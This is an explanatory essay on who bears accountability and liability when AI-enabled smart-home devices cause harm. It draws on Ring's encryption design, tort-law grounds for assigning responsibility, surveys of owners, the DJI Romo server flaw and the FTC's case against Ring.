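# Who is responsible when AI in the smart home causes harm

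## What is in a smart home, who controls it, and what goes wrong?

A smart home is a dwelling in which a network links appliances and services so that people can monitor and control them from inside or outside the home. *Smart Homes* (Hall, Maglaras and colleagues, 2020) sorts the equipment into six groups: environmental controls such as lighting and water meters, security, entertainment, domestic appliances, communications, and health. A smart-home device is any such household product that connects to a network and senses, decides or acts. Even ordinary devices gather personal data. In a June 2026 statement carried by Wired-Gov, Andrew Laughlin of the consumer group Which? complained of air fryers that track their owners' location and washing machines that require a date of birth.

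Older devices mostly followed fixed rules, such as sending a phone alert when something moved. Many current ones pass what they sense to an AI model, which identifies a visitor, describes a scene or carries out a spoken request. When one of these devices causes harm, several firms and people have usually contributed.

Published figures on how common smart home devices are depend heavily on what is counted. Amazon puts worldwide purchases of devices with Alexa, its voice assistant, at more than 600 million. In October 2026, it added that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using the newest version of Alexa (Amazon, 2026). Some of those customers may not own a speaker, because an Alexa shopping assistant alone had over 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*).

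Surveys are a better guide to what people have at home. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) found that about one US adult in three had a smart speaker in February 2026, and fewer had a thermostat, doorbell or vacuum with AI features. The market researcher Parks Associates estimates that 27% of US households with internet access, or roughly 33 million homes, have a video doorbell, with or without AI. A Reviews.org poll of 1,000 adults, reported in PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026), put the figure at 39%. That gap is too wide for chance in a sample of 1,000, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of household or asked different questions.

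In 2024, 70% of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 used some connected device, but Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) shows that televisions account for much of this. Only 14% used a connected energy system, 13% a smart appliance and 12% a connected security device. Euronews (2025), citing Eurostat, reports a figure of 16% for assistants in smart speakers.

### One recording, from the doorstep to the phone

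Many parties handle a doorbell clip. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), a white paper from the Amazon subsidiary that leads the US doorbell market, describes the clip's route in detail. It covers a new default form of encryption, which Amazon began to roll out in phases in September 2026. Suppose a courier walks up to a door with a recent Ring camera.

A component maker built the sensor that registers movement and the chip that compresses the picture into video frames. The account holder, meaning the household member whose login controls the doorbell, decided where to mount it and so how much of the street it overlooks.

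Software on the doorbell then encrypts each frame with a key that changes every five minutes and sends it to Ring's cloud, the remote servers that run the service. Ring writes and updates this software. Some older cameras cannot encrypt this way, so Ring adds the new layer of encryption only when their video reaches its servers.

The cloud stores the encrypted frames and the time of recording. For 24 hours, Ring also keeps a copy of the keys in an isolated computing environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Ring says its operators cannot access the keys there and that it permanently deletes its copy after the 24 hours. Under the previous default, which applies until a customer's account moves over, Ring's cloud services can open the video and Ring does not delete its copy of the keys after 24 hours. The Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* described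 the older encryption as protecting against outsiders but not against Ring. Because Ring holds a copy of the keys for the first 24 hours, Amazon's comparison of the new arrangement to a lock maker that keeps no copy of the customer's house key is accurate only after that period.

Within those 24 hours, Ring's services fetch the keys they need, decrypt the clip and run AI models on it that detect objects, write a short description or make the footage searchable. Ring tells customers that Unusual Event Alert, a feature still in testing, notifies the account holder only about events that the system classes as unusual. Another feature, Familiar Faces, uses a faceprint, a numerical template of a face, to recognise people who come to the door again. Ring chooses the models and designs the features, while the account holder decides whether to turn them on.

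The courier has no control over the system, but it may keep a lasting record of them. Ring (2025) said, in answers published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that face matching happens in the cloud. It also said that the system deletes an unnamed person's profile if the camera does not see that person again within the customer's video storage period, which runs from 30 to 180 days. Under that rule, the profile of a courier who calls every week would never expire.

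Next the clip reaches the app. The account holder's phone has its own keys and can decrypt the video at any time. The account holder can also give access to other people, whom Ring calls shared users. They see only what the camera records after they join. Some roles allow a shared user to invite or remove others, and an installer's access expires automatically. If the account holder chooses end-to-end encryption, a stricter optional mode, Ring never receives the keys and the cloud AI features stop working. Shared users also lose their access, so one person's privacy setting can stop a spouse or flatmate from viewing the camera on their own front door.

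The encrypted clip stays in Ring's storage. When the account holder opens it, the app gives Ring temporary access to the key so that Ring can prepare the video for playback. The account holder may also download the clip, send it to friends or, in some areas, give it to the police. Ring's encryption does not protect those copies, and whoever receives one is responsible for keeping it safe.

Nearly all of this comes from Ring's own account of its system, and it covers only one company's design. Other manufacturers rely more on outside suppliers. AWS's *Kami Vision launched generative AI–powered home security solutions in one month* reports that Kami Vision, a camera maker, analyzes video with an Amazon model hosted in Amazon's cloud. If a Kami camera misdescribes a visitor, the error therefore involves both Kami, which sold the camera and wrote the model's instructions, and Amazon, which trained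 the model and runs the servers.

### The parties

The doorbell's route leaves out some of the people and firms who matter when something goes wrong. The fuller list runs as follows.

| Party | What it does or controls |
|---|---|
| Component maker | Supplies sensors, chips and radios, with any flaws in them |
| Manufacturer | Makes the device or sells it under its own name, and answers for its software and the cloud service it depends on |
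| Cloud host | Provides the servers that hold recordings and run models |
| Model supplier | Provides an AI model that another firm builds into its device or assistant |
| Platform | Links devices of different makes, so that one command can reach a lock, a lamp and a heater |
| Retailer | Chooses what to stock and deals with returns |
| Installer or landlord | Selects, places or sets up a device that other people will live with |
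| Account holder | Holds the login, turns features on, grants and removes access |
| Other residents | Live with the device, often with limited access or none |
| Bystanders | Guests, neighbours, domestic workers, couriers and others whom a device records or affects, and who neither bought nor control it |
| Regulators | Enforce the rules on personal data, security and product safety |

These are roles, and one company can fill several. Amazon owns Ring, hosts Ring's encryption keys, sells Ring doorbells in its own shop and supplies AI to other camera makers. It also runs a platform, and its newest Echo Dot speaker contains a hub that connects to thousands of compatible lights, locks and thermostats. A landlord, an installer or an account holder may each be the deployer, meaning the one who puts a device into use. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines "deployer"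 more narrowly and excludes personal, non-professional use.

### Four kinds of harm

What goes wrong falls into four broad kinds.

- In a data breach, someone obtains data without permission, as when the Chinese platform company Orvibo exposed two billion records from smart-home devices.
- Misuse by someone with access needs no break-in: a man moves out, his login still works, and he goes on watching the living-room camera.
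- A biased or mistaken judgement concerns a person, for example when a doorbell matches a visitor to the wrong name and the household calls the police.
- Unintended physical or financial damage covers the thermostat that shuts down in a freeze and lets the pipes burst, or the assistant that orders goods nobody wanted.

The distinction matters because different laws deal with each, and an injured person who relies on the wrong one may recover nothing. A breach is mainly a matter for data protection and security law, while burst pipes are mainly a matter for contract and product liability law. A single event can fall into more than one category. The Orvibo records included passwords, precise locations and household schedules, and Hall and colleagues point out that a burglar could have used them to work out when a house was empty.

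### Answering for harm and paying for it

People use "responsible" for two duties. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A company often has both duties, but it can have one without the other. A camera company may have to justify its use of faceprints to a regulator but owe no compensation to the people it recorded. It may also have to pay for a kitchen fire without ever having to explain how the fire began.

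In the EU and the UK, data protection law makes the controller accountable. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and two or more who decide together are joint controllers. Urquhart and Chen (2020), in *On the Principle of Accountability*, divide the central accountability provision of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) into two obligations: the controller must follow the regulation's principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. The GDPR does not specify to whom the controller must demonstrate this. An earlier international text, the Madrid Resolution, named at least the regulator and the person whose data are processed. Following the privacy scholar Charles Raab, Urquhart and Chen also describe increasingly strong forms of accountability: a bare record of what the controller did, an account that others may question and contest,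 and finally sanctions.

A householder can be a controller too. Data protection law exempts purely personal or household activity, but Urquhart and Chen argue that courts have narrowed this exemption while widening the idea of joint control. They imagine a teenager formally asking his father to erase compromising footage from the family's camera, though they concede this may sound far-fetched.

Liability for injury and damage comes in two main forms, negligence and strict liability. For example, a connected oven might receive a software update, switch itself on overnight and set fire to a kitchen. Under negligence, the owner has to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by releasing the update without adequate testing. Under strict liability, the owner has to show that the oven was defective and that the defect caused the fire, and the manufacturer pays even if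 it tested the update thoroughly. The owner still has to prove the cause, which can be the hardest part in a connected home.

### Why blame is hard to place

Control of a smart home is split, so each party can point to a decision that belonged to another. For example, published questions to Ring about its Familiar Faces feature included whether it would seek consent from anyone other than the camera's owner. Ring replied that it expects customers to obey the law, and that a message in the app reminds them that they may need consent before identifying people. Ring therefore runs the face matching but leaves the duty to get consent to a householder who cannot see how the matching works. Whether the law accepts that division is a separate question.

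The product also keeps changing after the sale. Hall and colleagues divide a device's life into development, integration into the home, and use. The vendor is in charge of the first phase, and the householder connects and configures the device in the second. The maker of an ordinary kettle would largely be finished after the first phase, but the maker of a connected camera keeps some control throughout. According to Ring, a new camera often leaves the factory with older software and updates itself once the owner has set it up. A subscriber can later make a larger change by switching on AI-written video descriptions in the app, which Amazon offers for all the Ring doorbells and cameras it currently sells. Someone who bought a doorbell to see who was outside may then own one that interprets what visitors are doing. If it gets this wrong, inspecting the doorbell as it was sold will reveal little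 about the error.

People harmed by a smart home device may also lack access to its records. If the doorbell matched the courier to the wrong name and the household accused them of theft, the courier would want to know whether face matching was on, what the model reported, which version of the software was running and who watched the clip. Ring gives customers an activity log that nobody can alter unnoticed, but it lists devices joining and leaving and changes to the encryption mode, and only authorised devices can open it. Ring separately logs each time its cloud releases a key, but the courier has access to neither log.

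Encryption protects the household's footage from Ring, but it makes the problem worse for the courier. After the first day, Ring can no longer open the clip on its own, and the household that made the accusation holds the lasting keys, so the courier depends on that household for access. If the account holder loses every means of recovery and resets the account's encryption, nobody can read the earlier footage. The GDPR gives people a right to see the data that a controller holds about them, but that right is of limited use against a company that has discarded the key.

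## On what grounds should responsibility be assigned?

Lawyers and economists have proposed several grounds for deciding which of the people who contributed to a harm should be held responsible. In a smart home, the choice of grounds can change who that is. Suppose an indoor camera ships with the same password as every other unit of its model, and the parents who buy it never change the password. A stranger finds the camera online and watches the family and their nanny for a month.

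### Five grounds for choosing

The most familiar ground is fault, which makes whoever took too little care pay for the resulting harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it guards against, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Giving each camera its own password costs a manufacturer very little, and the UK government put unique passwords first among the 13 guidelines in its 2018 code of practice for connected products. The manufacturer is therefore at fault. The parents may be too, if the instructions clearly told them to change the password.

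Someone can be responsible for harm because they controlled its source, even if they weren't careless. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, from the 1860s, a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had hired competent people to build it, but the judges held that anyone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land keeps it there at their own risk. English courts have since narrowed that rule considerably. Data protection law relies on a similar idea when it places duties on the controller. Control of the camera was split between the parents, who chose the room it was in and could unplug it, and the manufacturer, which set the password and ran the servers.

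The argument from benefit is older still. The Roman jurist Paulus thought it natural for the advantages of a thing to go to whoever bears its disadvantages. Later lawyers also argued the reverse, that whoever profits from a risk should bear its losses. The manufacturer profited from the sale, and the parents gained a way to check on their child. This argument is little help in dividing the loss between them, but it gives a clear reason not to leave it with the nanny.

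Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the least expense, regardless of fault. He wanted the law to minimise the total of accident losses, prevention costs and the cost of running the legal system. A party that bears the losses has a reason to prevent the accidents that are cheap to prevent and to accept the rest. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, called Calabresi's book the most important in tort theory, the study of civil wrongs, for fifty years.

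Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made the test easier to use in 1972. They argued that a court can ask who was best placed to compare the costs and act on the result, rather than work out the costs itself. For the camera, that is the manufacturer, because it knows that thousands of units share a password and the parents probably don't.

The remaining ground is the ability to spread a loss. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and pass the cost to all its customers in small amounts, whereas the same loss may overwhelm the injured person. A large camera company can spread losses this way, but so can a home insurer that had nothing to do with the camera. Spreading the loss also gives nobody a reason to change the camera's password, and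 it can cover only the financial harm, not the experience of being watched.

All five grounds lead at least partly to the manufacturer in this case. They point to different people when a man moves out and keeps watching the home through a camera login that nobody cancelled. He is plainly at fault, but he may have no money to pay damages. The account holder controls access and could remove him in a minute, so may also be the cheapest cost avoider. The manufacturer earns money from the camera and could spread the loss, but it has no way of knowing that the couple has separated.

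### A worked example

In an invented example, a manufacturer sells 100,000 cameras with a flaw. Over the life of each camera, there is a 1% chance that someone exploits the flaw and costs the owner €300, so the expected loss is €3 per camera. The manufacturer can remove the flaw for €0.50 per camera. An owner can get the same protection for €10, perhaps by buying extra security for the home network.

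| Who acts | Cost per camera | Cost for 100,000 cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €3.00 in expected losses | €300,000 |
| The manufacturer | €0.50 | €50,000 |
| Every owner | €10.00 | €1,000,000 |

No sensible owner spends €10 to avoid an expected loss of €3. If the law leaves the loss with owners, they do nothing and lose €300,000 in total. If the manufacturer has to compensate them, it fixes the flaw, because the fix costs €0.50 per owner and compensation would cost an average of €3. Even if the manufacturer adds the full €0.50 to the price, owners are on average €2.50 better off. Judge Hand's comparison also places responsibility on the manufacturer, because its precaution costs less than the expected harm, while the owner's costs more.

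If buyers could see the flaw, they would pay up to €3 extra for a camera without it, and a manufacturer could earn that by spending 50 cents. There would then be little need for the law. *Security by Expectation* (Kustosch, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, explains that this seldom happens because the information buyers get at the point of sale is incomplete or inconsistent. Studies find that buyers do prefer secure devices and would pay more for them. Economists call this a market for lemons, where sellers have little reason to make good products because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones.

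Different figures can change the answer. Suppose owners could protect themselves with a one-minute setting, worth 20 cents of their time. They would then be the cheapest cost avoiders, but only if at least about nine in ten of them used it. If fewer did, the manufacturer's 50-cent fix would be cheaper overall. Nine in ten is a lot to expect, since a US government survey, *Survey on Smart Home Users' Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions* (Haney, Acar and colleagues, 2025), found that only 49% of smart-home users said they had set a password or PIN on their device or its app.

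Suppose instead that the attacker uses the owners' cameras to flood other people's websites with traffic, as the Mirai network of hijacked devices did in 2016. The chance is still 1% and the loss still €300, but strangers bear it. An owner now has no financial reason to pay €10 for protection, or even 50 cents more for a better camera. A manufacturer that fixes the flaw spends €50,000 and gains no sales. If neither the owners nor the manufacturer act, strangers lose €300,000.

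Even a fully informed buyer loses nothing when their camera is used to attack someone else, so better product labels would not get security flaws fixed. Economists call a cost that a sale imposes on outsiders an externality. The outsiders cannot bargain for safer cameras because they do not know in advance which ones will be used against them. The pressure to fix the flaws has to come from a legal duty or from victims' claims for compensation, which are hard to bring.

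Calabresi's test gives an awkward result in this version. If the whole loss fell on one website that could have bought traffic filtering for €20,000, that website would be the cheapest cost avoider. Three such websites would together spend €60,000, more than the manufacturer's fix, so the answer would depend on how many needed protection. Many people would think it unfair to hold the websites responsible, however many there were, because they did nothing wrong and gained nothing from the cameras. Similarly, the nanny could have avoided the stranger's gaze by never entering the living room. The test counts a burden on the person harmed like any other cost, and we need the grounds of fault and benefit to explain why that is wrong.

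### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for it, and better records do not necessarily help.

A break-in to a home camera account can depend on lapses by several parties. For example, the owner reuses a password from a shopping site, the site loses its customers' passwords in a breach, and the camera's manufacturer lets people log in from a new phone with a password alone. A stranger tries the stolen password, and it works. The stranger would have failed if the owner, the shop or the manufacturer had acted differently, so each can truthfully say that its own lapse would have been harmless without the others. Each lapse is also common, which makes it hard to single one out as the real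 cause.

Thompson considered two usual solutions, blaming the person at the top and blaming the whole group. He rejected both as general answers because the person at the top may not have known what was happening, and collective blame lets each member off lightly. He preferred to judge individuals by what they did and knew.

Compensation is easier to assign than blame, because the law can name one party in advance, usually the manufacturer, to pay the injured person and then recover what it can from the others. The householder does not have to work out who supplied which chip, server or AI model. But the manufacturer may have to pay for mistakes it could not correct. Kustosch reports that device makers depend on their component suppliers to fix vulnerabilities in time. A small camera company that rents its AI model from a much larger firm may also be unable to negotiate a contract that makes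 the larger firm pay for errors.

AI adds a further difficulty, because the cost of prevention may be unknown. A shared password can be fixed at a known cost, but there may be no such fix for a model that occasionally mistakes a courier for a burglar. Calabresi and Hirschoff's version of the test still works here. A householder sees the model's results at one front door, while the manufacturer can measure its errors at thousands and decide whether to change the model, add a warning or withdraw the feature.

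### Who owes an explanation at home, and to whom?

The nanny could be compensated without learning what the stranger saw or why the camera was so easy to enter. Those questions are a matter of accountability, which Urquhart and Chen trace to 1980 guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The guidelines made controllers accountable for following data protection principles but, unlike the GDPR, did not require them to demonstrate that they had done so. According to Urquhart and Chen, the GDPR's accountability provision, read together with its article on controllers' general duties, arguably requires a controller to demonstrate compliance with the entire regulation.

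A controller's duties can be grouped into seven requirements: it should limit the data it collects, restrict transfers abroad, respond to people's requests, be open about what it does, have a lawful basis for it, keep the data secure, and allocate and document its responsibilities. European regulators have explained that the GDPR deliberately doesn't specify to whom a controller must account, so that this can be decided case by case.

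In a home, the audience for an explanation may be a spouse, a child or a visiting plumber, and the person giving it may be the relative who set up the camera. Urquhart and Chen call such a relative a "domestic data controller", a role that depends on the scope of the household exemption.

Official guidance on how to demonstrate compliance is written for organisations. It recommends staff training, internal audits, data protection officers and written records, none of which a family is likely to have. It also recommends technical measures such as encryption and protective default settings, which a family mostly has to accept as the manufacturer supplies them.

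The seven requirements therefore divide unevenly between the two. The parents can point the camera away from the nanny's bedroom, tell her it is there and show her the recordings. They cannot choose the country where the manufacturer stores the footage, and they may never learn that someone has copied it from the cloud. The GDPR gives controllers 72 hours to report many breaches, but that deadline is of little use when the controller cannot detect the breach. Urquhart and Chen examine whether tools that monitor a home network for suspicious activity could help, but warn that these can be hard to use and that control over devices can reinforce one person's power over the rest of the household.

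*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares 30 interviews from Jordan in 2022 with 28 from 2025, covering households, domestic workers, policymakers and activists. Between the two rounds, Jordan passed a data protection law without making clear how it applied inside private homes. Households decided for themselves how the law applied, and employers who had justified their cameras as security began to justify them as legal.

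Most domestic workers in Jordan are migrant women who cannot change jobs without their employer's written approval, so they are poorly placed to demand an explanation. The study's sample is small and this sponsorship system gives employers unusual power, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. Still, the study is evidence against assigning responsibility by control alone. If whoever controls a device is responsible for it, the person who has to answer for a camera may also have the power to silence complaints about it.

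### Whom do owners hold responsible?

Owners' opinions cannot show who ought to be responsible, but they have some legal weight. As Kustosch points out, recent EU laws on product liability and device security refer to what users can reasonably expect.

The most detailed study of how owners divide responsibility comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *It's the Company, the Government, You and I* (Haney, Acar and Furman, 2021) draws on interviews with 40 smart-home users. A companion report, *User Perceptions of Smart Home Privacy and Security* (Haney, Furman and Acar, 2020), describes the method. A recruitment company found 33 of the participants and the researchers added seven government employees, all from the Washington, DC, area. Thirty-two participants had installed and managed their devices, while eight only used them. The researchers interviewed them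 in person between February and June 2019, for an average of 41 minutes each. Two researchers independently sorted each transcript by topic and then resolved their differences.

Participants described consumers, manufacturers and third parties such as the government as depending on one another to carry out their responsibilities. They worried about security and privacy where they thought manufacturers or third parties were falling short. Many also felt that their own responsibility was limited because their devices offered few options or they did not know how to do more.

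*Perceptions of Smart Home Privacy and Security Responsibility, Concerns, and Mitigations* (Haney, Furman and colleagues, 2019) reports preliminary counts from the first 15 interviews. For privacy, 11 people gave at least some responsibility to manufacturers, eight to themselves and four to the government. For security, nine people named manufacturers, nine themselves and only one the government.

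In this early group, people who accepted some responsibility were more likely to protect themselves. Seven of the eight who accepted responsibility for privacy had taken at least one protective step, such as changing a setting or covering a camera, compared with three of the six who accepted none. For security, seven of the nine who accepted responsibility had taken a protective step. Among the others, one person occasionally changed passwords.

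These numbers are too small to conclude much from, and the influence could run either way, since people who have gone to some trouble may come to feel responsible. One man who accepted responsibility for privacy had covered his cameras only because his wife asked him to. The evidence from the full group of 40 is also limited, because all but two had a university degree, nearly all owned at least three devices, and they lived in a wealthy region. The researchers also relied on what people said they did. They interviewed only active users, so the study cannot show what guests, cleaners or couriers think.

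The later NIST survey by Haney and colleagues recruited 401 US users through an opt-in panel, and each answered questions about one of five device types. NIST collected the answers in February 2022, before many of today's AI features existed, and published the results in December 2025. For each party, the table gives the lowest and highest shares, across device types, of users who considered it "mostly" or "completely" responsible for security.

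| Party | Responsible now | Should ideally be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 53–74% | 56–76% |
| The manufacturer | 51–56% | 65–75% |
| The government | 23–35% | 21–42% |

Users wanted manufacturers to do more, but they did not want to give up their own share of the responsibility. Only about 80 people answered for each type of device, so the differences between devices are uncertain.

European research has produced similar findings. A German consumer study published by DIN, the national standards body, found that people were willing to take a high degree of personal responsibility for their devices, but some struggled to do so because the settings were too complicated. Consumers also wanted stricter rules or bans on unsafe products. In its review of earlier research, *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) notes that even owners who understand privacy risks often leave them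 to the manufacturer, the internet provider or the state, because they do not see what they could do themselves.

In *Measuring Up to (Reasonable) Consumer Expectations*, Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2023) gave 862 people short scenarios in which a device might be infected or invading someone's privacy, varying the device, the incident and the response. They asked what manufacturers and users would do and should do, and the two sets of answers differed considerably. People generally thought manufacturers should help resolve security incidents, but they were unsure whether manufacturers would respond to privacy problems at all.

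There is a similar gap with security updates. Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025) found in *Regulating Smart Device Support Periods* that consumers in several EU countries expected longer support than manufacturers usually provide. Courts should be careful with such findings, because if "reasonable" comes to mean only what people realistically expect, years of poor service could lower the legal standard.

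### The case against placing most responsibility on manufacturers

Security expenses include better hardware, years of updates and certification, according to the research that Kustosch reviews. Security teams struggle to win budgets because it is hard to measure attacks that never happened. Higher prices eventually pass the costs on to customers, including careful ones who would have protected themselves and poorer ones who wanted the cheapest camera.

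The reply is that customers already pay, though very unevenly. In the worked example, 99 owners in 100 lose nothing and one loses €300. When the loss falls on strangers, the camera is cheap partly because other people bear its costs. But if the fix cost €5 per camera, more than the €3 expected loss, the only remaining argument for making the manufacturer pay would be that it could spread the loss.

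Small firms have a better complaint, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a fix. Suppose the 50-cent fix is a single €50,000 engineering job shared across 100,000 cameras. A start-up that sells 5,000 cameras would pay €10 for each, far more than the harm it prevents. But the person harmed loses just as much whether the camera came from a start-up or a large company. If 20 such start-ups buy the same camera module, the module's maker can do the job once and bring the cost back to 50 cents per camera. The example therefore supports extending duties to component suppliers rather than exempting small firms. Not all manufacturers oppose regulation, either. Kustosch notes that people in the industry have repeatedly asked for concrete, binding rules because the existing standards are vague.

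Open-source developers, who publish code for anyone to use, are a different case. A volunteer whose code ends up in a smart lock may earn nothing from it, may not know the lock exists and cannot update it. The volunteer could still be the cheapest cost avoider, if correcting one line would repair every product that uses the code. But making volunteers pay would probably reduce the amount of free code without making it safer. It makes more sense to hold the lock's manufacturer responsible, since it chose the code, profits from it and controls the updates. That solution fails when someone installs free home-automation software on their own computer, because there is no manufacturer and the user has taken over much of its role.

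The last objection is that owners may stop bothering with passwords and updates if manufacturers always pay. The early NIST interviews lend this some support. But compensation does not undo a month of being watched, so owners still have a strong reason to take care. Courts can also reduce a payment when the owner ignored a clear warning. And some apparent carelessness is reasonable. Kustosch describes how manufacturers bundle security fixes with changes to a device's features, so an owner who refuses an update may be refusing a change they do not want.

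The objection is strongest when only the household has the necessary information. Nobody else can know that a former partner should lose access or that a new nanny does not know about the camera. The account holder has to act in those cases, although the manufacturer decides how many steps it takes to remove a login and whether the app lists everyone who still has one.

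## Who answers when recordings and data from the home get out?

A household can shut out a former partner by cancelling his login, but it cannot protect itself from a mistake on the manufacturer's server that an outsider may exploit. The company's own staff may be able to get recordings without any such mistake, and police can sometimes get footage without asking the household. The law treats each of these routes differently, even if the same living-room clip gets out.

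### One login, 7,000 vacuums

In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The vacuum was a Romo, a model with a camera and a microphone from the Chinese drone maker DJI. Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted his own robot's token, the digital key that proves a user's right to connect. When his program presented the token, about 7,000 Romos responded. The Verge broke the story, which Digitpatrox republished as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed*.

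The robots exchange messages with DJI through a central server called a broker. Each robot sends its messages under its own heading, and an app subscribes to the headings it needs. A broker should check that a token is genuine and that its holder may read the requested heading. DJI's broker did not make the second check (DroneXL, 2026), so anyone with one valid token could subscribe to every heading at once.

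During a demonstration on 10 February, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. DJI's home batteries, which used the same servers, brought the total above 10,000. The Verge's reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo, and from another country he produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. He said he had also looked and listened through a robot's camera and microphone in a test with a friend. DroneXL had earlier praised the Romo for storing its maps on the device instead of in the cloud, but that was little protection if the robot would send its map to a stranger.

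DJI says it found the fault in an internal review in late January, released a first fix on 8 February and completed a second on 10 February. It told The Verge on 10 February that it had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, the reporter watched thousands of robots report to Azdoufal's laptop. By then DJI had blocked his access to other people's cameras and microphones, but it later admitted that the first fix had not reached all its servers. By the next morning he could see no robots at all.

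Azdoufal doubts that DJI discovered the fault by itself, and no public evidence settles the question. DJI's statements about misuse also changed. In February it said that nearly all the activity it had identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI's later account, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, does not mention those exceptions and reports no evidence that anyone misused user data. The February statement concerned live video, not the floor plans and cleaning records that had reached the laptop of someone who owned none of those homes.

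DroneXL reported on 17 February that DJI's fixes that month had left at least one other serious flaw open and that the company had promised to close it within weeks. DJI later agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

### Who could have prevented it?

The owners had no way to see the fault and no setting that would have corrected it. The Romo has a security PIN for its camera, but Azdoufal could view his own robot's video without entering it.

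Amazon's cloud business stored some of the data, but DJI decided which login could read which messages. Anthropic's tool made Azdoufal's work easier. In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) warns that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. Still, Azdoufal was examining a machine he owned, and a more skilled engineer could have done it by hand. If the AI had refused to help, DJI's server would have been just as open. The tools do raise the chance that someone finds a flaw, and under Judge Hand's comparison, a higher chance of harm makes it more careless to leave out a cheap precaution.

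That leaves DJI, which was at fault, controlled the server and could have prevented the exposure most cheaply, so all the grounds for responsibility apply to it. Limits on who may read which messages are a standard part of this kind of system, and other manufacturers show that better security is possible. The Verge notes that South Korean agencies reported flaws in 2025 that could expose video or photos from vacuums made by Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal, while Samsung and LG models received high marks. The Romo also held three security certifications, which evidently did not guarantee a safe server.

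DJI has since given owners more control. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* describes a mode for the Romo 2, due in the last quarter of 2026, that cuts the app's internet connection so that photos and videos do not reach outside servers. Owners who turn it on no longer have to trust DJI's servers with that footage, but presumably can no longer check on the robot from work.

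### Ring's staff and Ring's intruders

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Ring over spying by staff and attacks by outsiders. Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to every customer's videos until September 2017. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 anyone with access could download them freely. One employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women over about three months, picking out cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a female colleague reported him, her supervisor first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took the report further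 only after noticing the man was watching "pretty girls".

Ring narrowed access in stages, but the complaint describes further incidents. An employee watched a female colleague's stored videos in January 2018. That May, another gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings. Ring learned of the incidents because people reported them, and the FTC alleged that the company did not know how many others it had missed.

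Some staff watched customers' videos as part of their work, labelling people and objects to train Ring's algorithms. The FTC alleged that before January 2018 Ring relied on dense terms of service and did not properly ask customers for consent.

Outsiders mostly got into Ring accounts by trying passwords stolen from other websites or using software to guess passwords. According to an internal Ring document from 2019, a single internet address could make thousands of login requests per second, when about half a dozen a day would have been appropriate. Between January 2019 and March 2020, attackers compromised about 55,000 US customers' accounts. They spoke through some of the cameras, shouting racist slurs at children and threatening an elderly woman. One child became so afraid of her bedroom that she needed therapy.

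In its announcement, the FTC said hackers reached the videos, live streams and profiles of about 55,000 customers. According to the complaint, which is more precise, intruders went beyond logging in on at least 910 accounts, covering about 1,250 devices, and opened a video, watched a live stream or viewed the customer's profile. Intruders also had working access to the other customers' cameras, which is serious, but the complaint does not establish that they used it.

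Customers who reused passwords contributed to those break-ins. In May 2019, Ring offered customers two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password, but fewer than 2% adopted it that year. A limit on repeated login attempts would have covered every customer, and the FTC alleged that such measures were readily available and fairly cheap.

Ring replied, in a statement quoted in The Record's *FTC*, that it had fixed the problems years earlier, before the FTC began its inquiry. It disagreed with the allegations and denied breaking the law. The complaint describes many of the improvements, but according to its timeline, Ring made several of the most important ones after the attacks or after staff had reported misconduct.

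### What the FTC can and cannot get

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company deceives customers if it misstates or leaves out something that matters to them. The FTC argued that Ring deceived customers by selling cameras as a secure way to watch private rooms. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs. This test is close to Hand's weighing of costs against harm, except that the harm must also be something consumers could not reasonably avoid.

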